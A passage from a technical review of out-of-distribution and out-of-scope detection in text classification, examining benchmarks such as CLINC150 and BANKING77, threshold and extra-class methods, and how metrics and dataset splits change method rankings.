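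In one example, a small image classifier was trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested on dogs. Telling cats from vehicles does not require the features that distinguish cats from dogs, and images of the two animals overlapped almost completely in the classifier's feature space. A Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both ID and OOD images to estimate how much information the features contained for separating them. On a difficult set of unseen classes, the classifier made errors with every backbone they tried, including a very large pretrained one. They call these errors irreducible, but the test shows only what a linear rule can extract from the features.

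Their objection extends to methods such as perplexity, which score how probable an input is under a model of the ID data. The best test would compare that probability with the input's probability under the OOD distribution, which is usually unknown. Suppose ID data are numbers normally distributed around 0 and OOD data are numbers normally distributed around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ID data flags numbers far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 85.5%. A model wrongly centred far below 0 flags larger numbers and has an AUROC of 92.1%. A language model that predicts ID text better may therefore be a worse detector.

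The objection also applies to outlier exposure. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, it improved the detection of most unseen classes but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes that came from other sources or were degraded by noise, blur and similar damage. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

This experiment uses images, and the paper has no equivalent for text. A text version could train an SST-2 classifier with Wikipedia sentences as outliers, then measure its accuracy on Yelp reviews. The paper's only language test, with the MNLI classifier, did not use outlier exposure. That test's figures are also inconsistent. For QNLI, the share of missed outliers is above 92% in the main text but 83% to 88% in the appendix.

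How much the loss of accuracy matters depends on what the system does with unfamiliar inputs. If a bank wants its chatbot to handle customers who write in a new style, outlier exposure could make the chatbot worse at handling them. If the bank instead wants staff to read every message from an unfamiliar source, the classifier's accuracy on those messages matters much less. Lower accuracy on ordinary messages would be a problem in both cases.

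Some poor detection results also come from benchmark errors, a simpler cause than the one Li and colleagues describe. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that the OOD set of a widely used benchmark included a class from the training data, and that correcting the protocol raised AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%.

### One classifier, different test pairs

Comparing several scores on the same trained classifier avoids the backbone differences that complicate the perplexity experiment. Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) compared eight scores this way in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa Base with five seeds for each ID dataset and stopped training when results on ID validation data no longer improved.

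Their first scenario used headlines from seven news classes as ID data and varied how far the OOD texts were from those headlines. MSP had an AUROC of 74.2% on ten other news classes, 74.8% on tweets, 84.2% on SST-2, 96.6% on IMDB and 95.1% on texts in other languages. The nearest-neighbour score was the best of the eight scores on every test set.

The results for ViM, which combines a text's embedding with its logits, varied much more. It beat MSP by 14 points on tweets but trailed it by 6 points on IMDB. Baran and colleagues suspect that ViM has trouble with long texts when the classifier learned from short ones. A study with only IMDB and Yelp as OOD data would have ranked ViM below MSP, despite its large lead on tweets.

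They also made nonsense headlines by drawing random words from the headlines of each class. No score had an AUROC above 68% on nonsense made from the known classes. These headlines still contained words typical of a known topic, which was apparently enough for the classifier to treat them as familiar.

The second scenario separated semantic from background shift. For semantic shift, Baran and colleagues trained on newsgroups about one subject (computers, politics or sports) and treated each of the other two as OOD. For background shift, they did the same with IMDB, SST-2 and Yelp. Each type of shift has six pairs, and the table averages their AUROCs. GradNorm uses the size of the gradients in the classification layer.

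| Average over | MSP | Energy | GradNorm | Nearest neighbour | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six newsgroup pairs | 93.0% | 95.7% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.1% |
| Six review pairs | 81.9% | 81.3% | 72.2% | 92.3% | 91.2% |
| All 12 pairs | 87.5% | 88.5% | 83.7% | 94.4% | 94.6% |

The methods rank differently in each row. MSP is last of the five on newsgroups, third on reviews and fourth overall. The difference between MSP and energy on reviews is small compared with the variation between seeds, but the reversal between MSP and GradNorm is not. GradNorm beat MSP on all six newsgroup pairs and lost to it on all six review pairs.

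The overall ranking of those two scores therefore depends on how many pairs of each kind a benchmark contains. Given these averages, GradNorm would be slightly ahead of MSP with five newsgroup pairs for every review pair, and slightly behind with four. Neither ratio is more correct unless it matches the mix of texts a particular system will receive.

The same pairs can give quite different results in different studies. On the six review pairs, MSP averaged 70.2% in Arora and colleagues' experiment and 81.9% in Baran and colleagues', although both used RoBERTa Base. With SST-2 as ID data and Yelp as OOD data, the figures were 57.5% and 75.7%. The studies used different stopping rules and test data. Baran and colleagues tested on 20,000 SST-2 texts averaging fewer than ten words, while Arora and colleagues used the standard validation set.

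Most of these benchmarks test one kind of shift at a time. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) combines two kinds in image and text data by adding a new class to the test set and changing the background of the known classes. In such a test, a detector that flags every unfamiliar style would wrongly flag many examples of known classes.

The amount of training data can also change how detectors rank. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (*No True State-of-the-Art?*, 2021) compared detectors on 16 pairs of image datasets, using a standard training procedure and no OOD data for tuning. With the full training sets, the Mahalanobis score beat ODIN, which adjusts the softmax confidence, on 12 of the 16 pairs. With a tenth of the training data, it did so on only three. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the drop to the score's covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate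 from few examples.

They also constructed two small datasets to show that neither confidence nor distance is always better. In the first, the OOD points lie far beyond one of the known classes, on the side away from the decision boundary. A linear classifier is more confident about them than about the ID points, so MSP has an AUROC of 0%, while a distance score has 100%. In the second, the OOD points lie near the boundary and close to a few stray ID points, and MSP has an AUROC of 100%, while the distance score has 32.5%.

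Researchers have not settled on a standard set of pairs of in-distribution (ID) and OOD texts. Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) note this in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* and adopt the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues had used. Their new detector, TRUSTED, averages a text's embeddings from all layers of the backbone and measures how central the result is among the training texts. Its average AUROC was 97.0%, compared with 93.8% for the Mahalanobis score, but the ranking depended on the ID data. With SST-2, TRUSTED led by 93.8% to 86.3%, while with the questions in TREC, the Mahalanobis score led by 99.0% to 97.6%.

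## CLINC150: thresholds against training on out-of-scope queries

In most of the tests so far, the OOD texts came from other datasets or from classes that researchers had left out of training. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, collected theirs specifically to study this problem. Their dataset of digital-assistant requests, CLINC150, includes 1,200 out-of-scope queries, which match none of the supported intents. They used it to compare a confidence threshold with classifiers trained on real out-of-scope queries.

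### Collecting queries that fit no intent

CLINC150 has 150 intents in ten domains, such as banking, travel and small talk. Larson and colleagues asked crowd workers what they might say to an assistant about each domain, and grouped the answers into intents by hand. Workers then rephrased queries or wrote new ones to fit a scenario. Each intent has 100 training, 20 validation and 30 test queries, which makes 22,500 across all intents.

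Some of the out-of-scope queries were mistakes by workers who meant to write a query for one of the 150 intents but wrote one that matched none of them. Workers wrote the others in response to prompts on topics from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, with at most four queries per prompt. Only about 69% of the queries from these prompts were out of scope, so people who knew all 150 intents had to check them. Of the 1,200 out-of-scope queries, 100 are for training, 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

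This procedure removes many of the superficial cues that can make OOD texts easy to spot. Crowd workers wrote both the in-scope and out-of-scope queries, and Larson and colleagues lowercased all the text and removed punctuation at the ends of sentences. "How are my sports teams doing" is out of scope, while a question about credit-card rewards is in scope. Larson and colleagues contrast this with Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, in which the OOD texts came from a few coherent classes that differed substantially from the ID data.

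A random split could have put similar queries by the same worker in both the training and test sets, making the test unrealistically easy. Larson and colleagues therefore kept all of a worker's in-scope queries in one split and divided the out-of-scope queries by prompt. If queries from a prompt about sport had appeared in both sets, a classifier could have caught the test queries by learning that sport is out of scope, without getting any better at rejecting other unsupported requests.

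### Three ways to reject a query

The threshold scheme is the MSP detector, applied to an ordinary classifier with 150 classes. The extra-class scheme adds a 151st class, trained on out-of-scope queries, and rejects a query when that class gets the highest probability. In the binary scheme, one classifier labels each query as in scope or out of scope, and a second assigns intents only to the in-scope queries.

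For the binary scheme, Larson and colleagues had 15,000 in-scope training queries but only 250 out-of-scope ones, including 150 collected in addition to the standard 1,200. They addressed this imbalance in two versions of the training set. One reduced the in-scope queries to 1,000, and the other added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to the out-of-scope queries, for a total of 15,000.

Outlier exposure has no reject class and instead trains the classifier to give every intent equal probability when the input is an outlier. The extra-class scheme trains it to give 100% probability to an added "out of scope" class. The binary detector also learns an "out of scope" label, but separately from the intents.

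The extra class also differs from outlier exposure in its training data, which come from the same collection as the test queries, although from different prompts. The binary detector with Wikipedia sentences is closer to outlier exposure, because about 98% of its out-of-scope training texts come from an outside source. But it also trains on 250 queries from the same source as the test queries and has a reject label, so its results do not show how well outlier exposure would work on CLINC150.

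### The winner changes with the classifier

Larson and colleagues tested seven classifiers. Two of them, BERT and the ConvNet, are types of model described earlier. The support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier that uses word counts, and FastText averages the embeddings of short word sequences. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a simple neural network that takes ready-made sentence embeddings as input. DialogFlow and Rasa are platforms for building chatbots.

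The table shows out-of-scope recall, the percentage of the 1,000 out-of-scope test queries that each system rejected. The small set has 50 training queries per intent instead of 100.

| Classifier | Full set, threshold | Full set, extra class | Small set, threshold | Small set, extra class | Full set, extra class with 250 out-of-scope queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 18.0% | 14.5% | 13.0% | 18.6% | 29.8% |
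| FastText | 28.3% | 9.7% | 6.0% | 23.2% | 32.2% |
| DialogFlow | 26.7% | 14.0% | 20.5% | 14.1% | 28.5% |
| ConvNet | 30.9% | 18.9% | 25.5% | 22.2% | 34.2% |
| Rasa | 31.2% | 45.3% | 1.0% | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| MLP | 49.1% | 47.4% | 32.4% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| BERT | 52.3% | 40.3% | 58.9% | 40.9% | 59.2% |

On the full set, the threshold had the higher recall with every classifier except Rasa. Its recall was 12 points higher with BERT and 14 points lower with Rasa, so a study using only BERT and a study using only Rasa could have reached opposite conclusions.

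The amount of training data also mattered. With the MLP, the threshold was slightly ahead on the full set (49.1% against 47.4%) but almost 20 points behind on the small one (32.4% against 52.2%). The gap on the full set could easily be chance, because the paper reports one figure per system and no variation between runs. BERT's threshold did better on the small set than on the full one.

Most classifiers with an extra class rejected more out-of-scope queries when they had fewer in-scope examples to learn from. Larson and colleagues attribute this to the balance of the training data, in which out-of-scope queries make up 100 of 15,100 queries in the full set and 100 of 7,600 in the small one. Raising the number of out-of-scope queries to 250 in the full set increased recall for all seven classifiers. BERT's recall with the extra class rose to 59.2%, seven points above its recall with a threshold,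 so the 150 added queries reversed the ranking. A developer would need to collect and check about 217 prompted queries to get those 150 at a yield of 69%.

BERT's binary detector had a recall of 46.5% with the reduced in-scope set and 40.4% with Wikipedia sentences, well below the recall of the extra class trained on the same 250 out-of-scope queries. Recall was higher with the Wikipedia version than with the reduced set for the SVM, FastText and the ConvNet, but lower for BERT and the MLP, the two most accurate classifiers. The MLP's recall fell from 52.8% to 32.4%. Larson and colleagues nevertheless write that the Wikipedia version appears to improve on the reduced set.

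The detector may have learned mainly to recognise encyclopaedic prose, which would not help with out-of-scope test queries written in the same style as the in-scope ones. However, the two versions also used different numbers of in-scope queries, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of Wikipedia.

### How the threshold was tuned

MSP needs no out-of-scope examples to produce a score, but Larson and colleagues used 100 of them to choose a single threshold. They used other out-of-scope queries to train a classifier with an extra class. Both sets of queries came from the same collection as the test set.

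Larson and colleagues chose the threshold with the best validation score across all intents, counting out-of-scope as an intent. *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) treats this score as joint accuracy and argues that it underweights out-of-scope queries. The validation set has 3,000 in-scope queries and only 100 out-of-scope ones, so one point of in-scope accuracy counts as much as 30 points of out-of-scope recall. A threshold that caught all 100 out-of-scope queries but rejected 101 correctly classified in-scope ones would score worse than no threshold.

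This may explain why recall was near zero for some classifiers. Rasa's threshold caught 1.0% of out-of-scope queries on the small set and none on a version in which some intents had fewer training queries than others. If a classifier's confidence separates in-scope from out-of-scope queries poorly, accepting almost every query as in-scope gives the best validation score.

The 2020 paper instead chose the threshold with the highest sum of in-scope accuracy and out-of-scope recall. Its RoBERTa classifier had 92.9% in-scope accuracy and 90.2% out-of-scope recall, compared with 96.2% and 52.3% for BERT in 2019. The backbone and training loss also changed, so the new threshold rule may not account for the whole difference.

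Which of these two systems is better depends on how common out-of-scope queries are. At the validation set's rate of about 3%, BERT would handle 94.8% of all queries correctly and RoBERTa 92.8%. At the test set's rate of 18%, the figures are 88.2% for BERT and 92.4% for RoBERTa. Larson and colleagues therefore tuned their thresholds for a much lower rate of out-of-scope queries than the test set has.

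The classifier with the extra class was not adjusted in a comparable way. It rejected a query only when "out of scope" was the most probable class, although a developer could use the same validation queries to make it reject more or less readily. The two systems' reported recall was therefore measured at different settings. Larson and colleagues did not report AUROC, which would have avoided this problem.

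### Recall without precision

Larson and colleagues measured rejection by recall alone because they considered accepting an out-of-scope query the worse error, since the user gets a completely wrong response. A system that rejects a valid query can explain what it supports or ask the user to try again. This reasoning is reasonable for many chatbots, but a system that rejects every query has a recall of 100%.

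In-scope accuracy sets a lower bound on precision, because a rejected valid query counts as an error. BERT with a threshold got 3.8% of the 4,500 in-scope test queries wrong, so it rejected at most 171 of them. It also rejected 523 out-of-scope queries, so its precision was at least 75%. For Rasa's extra class, which had the highest recall in the paper at 66.0%, the same calculation gives a lower bound of about 62%. The true values could be much higher, because some in-scope errors were valid queries assigned to the wrong intent.

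The 2020 paper also reports precision, and its results show that recall alone can rank a worse classifier higher. A RoBERTa classifier trained on five examples per intent had a recall of 91.9%, compared with 90.2% for one trained on the full set, but its precision was only 53.9%, compared with 76.7%. These figures imply that the five-example classifier rejected about 790 valid queries and the fully trained one about 270.

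*Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) varied the number of intents a model could choose from. A search step selected the two, five or ten intents that best matched a query, and the model chose one of them or none. The test used 300 in-scope and 100 out-of-scope queries from CLINC150's test set.

| Model | Candidate intents | Out-of-scope queries rejected | Valid queries rejected |
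|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 2 | 83.0% | 15.2% |
| Laya | 10 | 99.0% | 48.8% |
| Jev | 2 | 84.0% | 3.3% |
| Jev | 10 | 75.0% | 3.1% |

The last column covers only valid queries whose correct intent was among the candidates. With ten candidates, Laya had almost perfect recall but rejected nearly half of those queries.

The bank chatbot receives 1,000 messages a day, 20 of them unsupported. At the ten-candidate rates, Laya would catch about 20 of the unsupported messages and Jev about 15, but Laya would also turn away about 478 supported requests, compared with 30 for Jev. Having to rephrase a request is a minor inconvenience, but asking almost half of the customers with supported requests to do so would make the chatbot hard to use.

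Reporting precision as well solves only part of the problem because precision, like AUPR, depends on the mix of queries. The 2020 paper also tested a five-example classifier on only the 15 banking intents, with the same 1,000 out-of-scope queries. This classifier rejected about 17% of valid queries, almost the same share as the five-example classifier for all 150 intents, but its precision was 92.5% instead of 53.9% because the banking test had only 450 valid queries to reject by mistake. The share of valid queries rejected is easier to compare across tests.

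### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers usually report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, alongside or instead of recall. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) compared a RoBERTa classifier that had an extra out-of-scope class with Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5, using the original test set of 4,500 in-scope and 1,000 out-of-scope queries. Claude Haiku 4.5 received a list of the intents but no training examples, and it could also answer "out of scope".

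Löwe and Silcock (2026), in *Agentic Clustering*, used the same 5,500 queries for a different task. Claude Opus 4.7 read samples of the unlabelled test queries and wrote a set of categories, and GPT-5-mini then assigned each query to a category or to none. The table below includes the 2020 threshold result for comparison. Precision for Claude Haiku and for RoBERTa with an extra class is calculated from their published recall and F1, and the clustering method's precision and F1 are calculated from its published counts.

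| System | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall | Out-of-scope precision | Out-of-scope F1 | Valid queries rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, threshold (2020) | 92.9% | 90.2% | 76.7% | 82.9% | 6.1% |
| RoBERTa, extra class (2026) | 96.0% | 58.1% | 98.2% | 73.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, list of intents (2026) | 89.2% | 85.6% | 84.4% | 85.0% | 3.5% |
| Categories by Claude Opus 4.7, applied by GPT-5-mini (2026) | Not reported | 89.1% | 90.3% | 89.7% | 2.1% |

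The clustering method has the highest F1, but comparing it with a trained classifier isn't fair because it derived its categories from the test queries. Löwe and Silcock also told the system that some queries would fit no category and, in the main setting, gave it a range for the number of categories within 20% of the true count. The clustering method did not use the intent labels, which the RoBERTa classifiers needed for training.

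Among the other three systems, Claude Haiku has the highest F1. Rodrigues and Vas conclude that Claude Haiku is far better than RoBERTa at recognising out-of-scope queries. However, they tested RoBERTa only with an extra class, and that version rejected only about ten valid queries. With a tuned threshold, the 2020 version had higher recall and in-scope accuracy than Claude Haiku, though it rejected more valid queries. Much of the 27-point recall gap in the 2026 study may therefore come from how readily each system rejects a query.

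Results also depend on the version of the dataset. Rodrigues and Vas trained RoBERTa on the version with 250 out-of-scope queries, while the copy distributed with the machine-learning library TensorFlow has 100. In the 2019 experiments, that difference alone changed the recall of BERT's extra class by 19 points.

*AutoIntent* (Alekseev, Solomatin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger advantage for thresholds. Their tool, which automatically chooses an embedding model, a classifier and a threshold, had 96.1% in-scope accuracy and an out-of-scope F1 of 76.8%. AutoGluon, another automated tool, used an extra class and had similar accuracy (95.8%) but an F1 of only 48.5%. Alekseev and colleagues attribute the difference to the tuned threshold, but the tools also build their classifiers differently. The paper does not specify the data split or the number of out-of-scope training queries, so its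 results may not be comparable with those in the table.

Some of the remaining errors are in the dataset's labels. Löwe and Silcock found a request for today's weather forecast marked as out of scope, although CLINC150 has a weather intent. They also found three queries about a lost school report card under the intent for reporting a lost bank card. A system is penalised for sensibly rejecting those three queries and loses out-of-scope recall if it answers the weather request.

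## How later studies split intent datasets

The original CLINC150 test set has 4,500 in-scope and 1,000 out-of-scope queries. Many later results labelled "CLINC150" use different test sets, because researchers moved queries between the training and test sets or held out some of the 150 intents.

In *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021) trained on 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents and treated the rest as unknown, a design called a known-intent split. They also moved all 1,200 out-of-scope queries into the test set, including the 200 meant for training and validation. With 25% of the intents known, the test set has 1,140 known queries and 4,560 unknown ones, so 80% of its queries are unknown, compared with 18% in the original. Almost three quarters of the unknown queries come from the intents left out of training.

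Zhang, Xu and Lin (2020) had already used a test of the same size with the same shares of known intents in *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary*. Zawbaa, Rashwan and colleagues (2024) used it again for their detector, DETER, in *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification*. Other researchers used fewer intents. *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* includes tests on one domain of 15 intents, and a 2021 study of pretrained transformers by Zhang and colleagues held out five of a domain's 15 intents.

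The table compares these designs. Macro-F1 is an average of the F1 scores of the separate classes.

| Study | Labelled training queries | Unknown test queries | Metrics | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larson and colleagues, 2019 | 100 for each of 150 intents | 1,000 out-of-scope | In-scope accuracy, out-of-scope recall | One figure per system |
| *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor*, single-domain test | 5 or 10 for each of 15 intents | 1,000 out-of-scope | In-scope accuracy; out-of-scope recall, precision and F1 | 10 |
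| Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | 5 or 10 for each of 10 intents | 350 from five hidden intents, or 1,000 out-of-scope | In-scope accuracy; out-of-scope recall and precision | 10 |
| Zhang, Xu and Lin | 100 for each known intent (25%, 50% or 75% of 150) | 1,200 out-of-scope, plus test queries from all hidden intents | Accuracy, macro-F1 | 10 |
| Zhan and colleagues | The same, plus artificial outliers | The same | Accuracy, macro-F1 | 10 |
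| Zawbaa and colleagues | The same, plus artificial outliers | The same | F1 for known and unknown classes | 5 or 10 (the paper gives both) |

### Unknown queries from the same domain

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues compared unknown queries from the classifier's own domain with unknown queries from elsewhere. They used CLINC150's banking and credit-card domains, and in each they left out of training five intents that resembled the other ten. The banking classifier, for example, learned "bill balance" but not "bill due", and "account blocked" but not "freeze account".

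The researchers used CLINC150's out-of-scope queries as the unknown queries from other domains. In a sample of 100, four related to banking and none to credit cards. The researchers built a third test from BANKING77, a collection of customer-service queries to a bank, labeled with 77 intents. They held out 27 of the intents at random and again used CLINC150's out-of-scope queries, because BANKING77 has none.

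| | Each CLINC150 domain | BANKING77 |
|---|---|---|
| Known intents | 10 | 50 |
| Hidden intents | 5 | 27 |
| Known queries for training, validation and test | 500, 500 and 500 | 5,905, 1,506 and 2,000 |
| Same-domain unknown test queries | 350 | 1,080 |
| Other-domain unknown test queries | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The five backbones were BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, ELECTRA and ToD-BERT, a version of BERT with further pretraining on task-oriented dialogues. In the main experiments, each learned from only five or ten examples per intent and used an MSP threshold to reject queries. RoBERTa, generally the best of the five, gave these results:

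| Test | Examples per intent | Recall, other domains | Recall, same domain | In-scope accuracy, other domains | In-scope accuracy, same domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 5 | 97.0% | 78.4% | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Credit cards | 5 | 96.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% | 64.5% |
| BANKING77 | 5 | 93.9% | 83.1% | 62.1% | 43.0% |
| Banking | 10 | 95.6% | 86.4% | 89.2% | 76.6% |
| Credit cards | 10 | 94.6% | 83.9% | 87.5% | 81.0% |
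| BANKING77 | 10 | 94.0% | 79.1% | 70.3% | 59.7% |

Recall was 9 to 19 points lower on same-domain queries, but in-scope accuracy also fell in five of the six rows. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each kind of unknown query, using validation queries of that kind. The threshold chosen for same-domain queries often rejected more in-scope queries too, so the drop in recall understates how much harder the task became. With ELECTRA and five examples per banking intent, recall was two points higher on same-domain queries, but in-scope accuracy was almost 11 points lower.

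A deployed chatbot uses one threshold for both kinds of unknown query, because there is no way to tell in advance which kind will arrive. The closest evidence for that situation is the 11 of 30 comparisons in which in-scope accuracy was identical for both kinds, where recall fell by 8 to 19 points.

Precision exaggerates the difference between other-domain and same-domain unknown queries on CLINC150. In the first row of the RoBERTa table, precision was 92.9% for queries from other domains and 78.6% for same-domain ones, although the detector wrongly flagged about 75 of the 500 valid queries in both tests. Most of the gap arises because the first test has 1,000 unknown queries and the second has 350. With 350 queries from other domains and the same recall, precision would have been about 82%.

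### Accuracy and macro-F1 with an unknown class

Known-intent splits usually group all unknown queries into one extra class, so a system that knows K intents has K + 1 possible answers. Accuracy is the share of all test queries that get the right answer. If u is the share of unknown queries, A the accuracy on known queries and R the recall on unknown ones, then:

accuracy = (1 − u) × A + u × R

Suppose detector A rejects queries often, with 80% accuracy on known queries and 95% recall on unknown ones. Detector B rejects queries less often, with 95% accuracy and 60% recall. In the table, only the mix of test queries changes.

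| Share of unknown queries | Where CLINC150 tests have this share | Accuracy of detector A | Accuracy of detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | Original test | 82.7% | 88.6% |
| 41% | 75% of intents known | 86.2% | 80.6% |
| 61% | 50% of intents known | 89.1% | 73.8% |
| 80% | 25% of intents known | 92.0% | 67.0% |

Detector B is better when fewer than 30% of queries are unknown, and detector A is better above that. A real known-intent split also changes the classifier, which learns fewer intents, but the mix of known and unknown queries alone can have a very large effect. Zhan and colleagues trained a classifier without any outliers, so it never learned to reject queries. Its accuracy was 57.4% with three quarters of the intents known, 38.8% with half and 19.8% with a quarter, although it probably labelled at least 96% of the known queries correctly each time.

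When a quarter of the intents are known, a system that rejects every query has 80% accuracy, which is higher than the 66.6% MSP scored in the same paper.

Macro-F1 penalizes rejecting every query because it gives each class equal weight. With 38 known intents, a system that rejects everything has an F1 of 88.9% on the unknown class and zero on the others, for a macro-F1 of 2.3%. But the unknown class then gets only one thirty-ninth of the weight, even though it contains 80% of the queries.

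Methods can therefore rank very differently on the two metrics. *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared 11 methods on BANKING77 with a quarter of the intents known. An adapted version of the Mahalanobis detector by Xu, Ren and colleagues had the third-highest accuracy, 77.2%, but the lowest macro-F1, 46.9%. Rejecting every query would have given 75.3% accuracy.

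Macro-F1 also has two definitions. One averages the classes' F1 scores, and the other takes the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall across classes. If one class has 100% precision and 50% recall and another has the reverse, the first definition gives 66.7% and the second 75%. The 2022 paper prints the second formula, but its published scores match the first.

Accuracy and macro-F1 can't be converted into AUROC, because they depend on the threshold and AUROC doesn't. Suppose every known query has an MSP of 0.95 and every unknown one has 0.7. AUROC is 100%, and a threshold of 0.8 separates the two groups perfectly. But with a threshold of 0.5 the detector rejects nothing, so its accuracy can't exceed 20% when 80% of queries are unknown. Accuracy and macro-F1 also count confusions between known intents, which don't affect AUROC.

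### One split, three sets of baseline scores

Even papers with the same nominal split report very different baselines. The table shows accuracy on CLINC150 with 25% of the intents known. All the methods use BERT, and all the figures are averages over ten runs.

| Method | Zhang, Xu and Lin, 2020 | Zhan and colleagues, 2021 | Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 47.0% | 66.6% | 53.4% |
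| DOC | 75.0% | 64.4% | 86.1% |
| DeepUnk | 81.4% | 68.6% | 87.2% |
| ADB | 87.6% | Not tested | 88.3% |

DOC trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each intent, each with its own threshold. DeepUnk, which Zhan and colleagues call LMCL, trains embeddings to keep intents apart, then looks for queries in sparse regions. Zhang, Xu and Lin's ADB draws a sphere around the average embedding of each known intent, learns the radius from known queries, and rejects any query that falls outside.

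MSP scored two points higher than DOC in the 2021 paper but 28 and 33 points lower in the other two. The papers used different training procedures, and different random choices of known intents may also have contributed to the disagreement. At least one published figure is probably a copying error. The 2021 paper reports a macro-F1 of 51.2% for MSP both with 25% of CLINC150's intents known and with 50% known, but its class-level scores imply about 68% when half are known.

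Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) built *TEXTOIR*, a shared toolkit meant to reduce such differences. It prepares the datasets, samples the known intents at a chosen ratio, and provides a common BERT backbone and standard code for training and testing each method. It covers CLINC150, BANKING77, StackOverflow and Snips.

The 2022 results come from this toolkit, which runs the methods in common code. The older methods did much better in it. ADB also improved slightly, but its lead over DOC shrank from 12.6 points to 2.2.

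The shared tests still put MSP at a disadvantage. The 2022 paper fixes its threshold at 0.5 because the rules allow no unknown queries for validation. Zhang and colleagues tuned theirs on unknown queries in 2021, which makes a suitable threshold much more likely. Zhang, Xu and Lin also found that MSP scored better with less labelled training data. They suggest a less thoroughly trained classifier is less confident, so more unknown queries fall below the threshold. Reporting AUROC alongside accuracy would show whether the scores or the threshold caused the poor results.

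### What the other datasets add

BANKING77 has many closely related intents in one domain, so holding some out of training tests finer distinctions than using unrelated requests does. StackOverflow has 20 classes of technical questions, with 1,000 question titles in each. A method that ranks high on CLINC150 can rank low on StackOverflow. One example is local outlier factor, which looks for texts in sparse regions of the embedding space. In the 2022 comparison, with a quarter of the classes known, it had the third-highest accuracy of 11 methods on CLINC150 (87.8%) and the second-lowest on StackOverflow (25.0%).

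Snips consists of voice-assistant requests with only seven intents, so treating 25% of them as known leaves about two for the classifier to learn. For ROSTD, which Gangal and colleagues released in 2020, annotators wrote more than 4,000 requests specifically to fall outside an existing dataset about alarms, reminders and weather. As with CLINC150's out-of-scope queries, a detector can be tested on these requests without removing any intent from training.

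Zawbaa and colleagues combined the two approaches by adding CLINC150's 1,200 out-of-scope queries to the BANKING77 and StackOverflow tests, alongside the hidden classes. However, they seem to have compared DETER with baseline scores from tests without those queries. With a quarter of BANKING77's intents known, they report an F1 for MSP of 50.5% on known intents and 39.4% on the unknown class. The average over 19 known intents and one unknown class is 49.9%, which matches the macro-F1 in the 2022 paper, whose test had only BANKING77's own 3,080 queries.

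The added queries can greatly raise the same detector's unknown-class F1. With 75% of BANKING77's intents known, the ordinary test has 2,320 known and 760 unknown queries. A detector that catches 80% of the unknown queries and wrongly rejects 10% of the known ones has an unknown-class F1 of 76.0%. If it also catches 95% of the 1,200 added queries, which are mostly unrelated to banking, its F1 rises to 88.7%. DETER scored 93.3% in this setting, and the best baseline scored 69.4%.

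The added queries can't explain DETER's higher F1 on known intents, because they can only add false matches to those intents. With a quarter of the intents known, DETER's lead was over 14 points. But the paper is unclear about which data DETER was trained on. It says that the hidden intents were reserved for testing, but also that "unselected intents" served as out-of-scope examples during training and validation. If these were the same intents, the test queries came from classes that DETER had already been trained to reject.

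### Unknown queries that a known intent covers

When a study hides an intent, the remaining intents may still be able to handle its queries. Dataset creators draw the boundary between two intents assuming that both are available. In the 2021 banking test, a request to freeze an account is unknown because "freeze account" is hidden. Löwe and Silcock quote a CLINC150 query about unfreezing an account, which belongs to "account blocked", an intent the classifier knows. If the bank handles both requests on the same page, sending a customer there to freeze an account is helpful, but the test counts it as an error. The same could happen with "bill due" if the screen for "bill balance" also shows the due date.

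Wrong labels have different effects in different splits. Löwe and Silcock found that five of the 30 test queries labeled "PIN change" in CLINC150 are about changing the name on a credit-card account. A system that sensibly rejects these queries loses accuracy if "PIN change" is a known intent in the split, but is scored as correct if the intent is hidden.

Larson and colleagues checked their unknown queries against the full list of intents. Checking against the reduced list would help in known-intent splits, but the check would have to be repeated for each random choice of intents.

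### Splits in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use different splits. In 2026, Löwe and Silcock kept the original test, as did Rodrigues and Vas, but the benchmark of typed decision models used only a small sample of it. The survey *Deep Learning Approaches for Multimodal Intent Recognition* (2025) still recommends TEXTOIR as a platform for this research, and TEXTOIR's tests hide a chosen share of the intents. Unknown queries make up from 18% to 80% of the test queries behind a "CLINC150" result, depending on which of these tests a paper uses.

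## Random seeds and random choices of held-out classes

There are 15,504 ways to divide the 20 newsgroups into 15 known topics and 5 unknown ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported an AUROC of 75% for MSP on one of these splits, and another could be much easier or harder. If a researcher hides the newsgroup on PC hardware but keeps the one on Mac hardware, many unknown posts will resemble a known class. If the researcher hides all five computer newsgroups, far fewer known classes will resemble the unknown posts.

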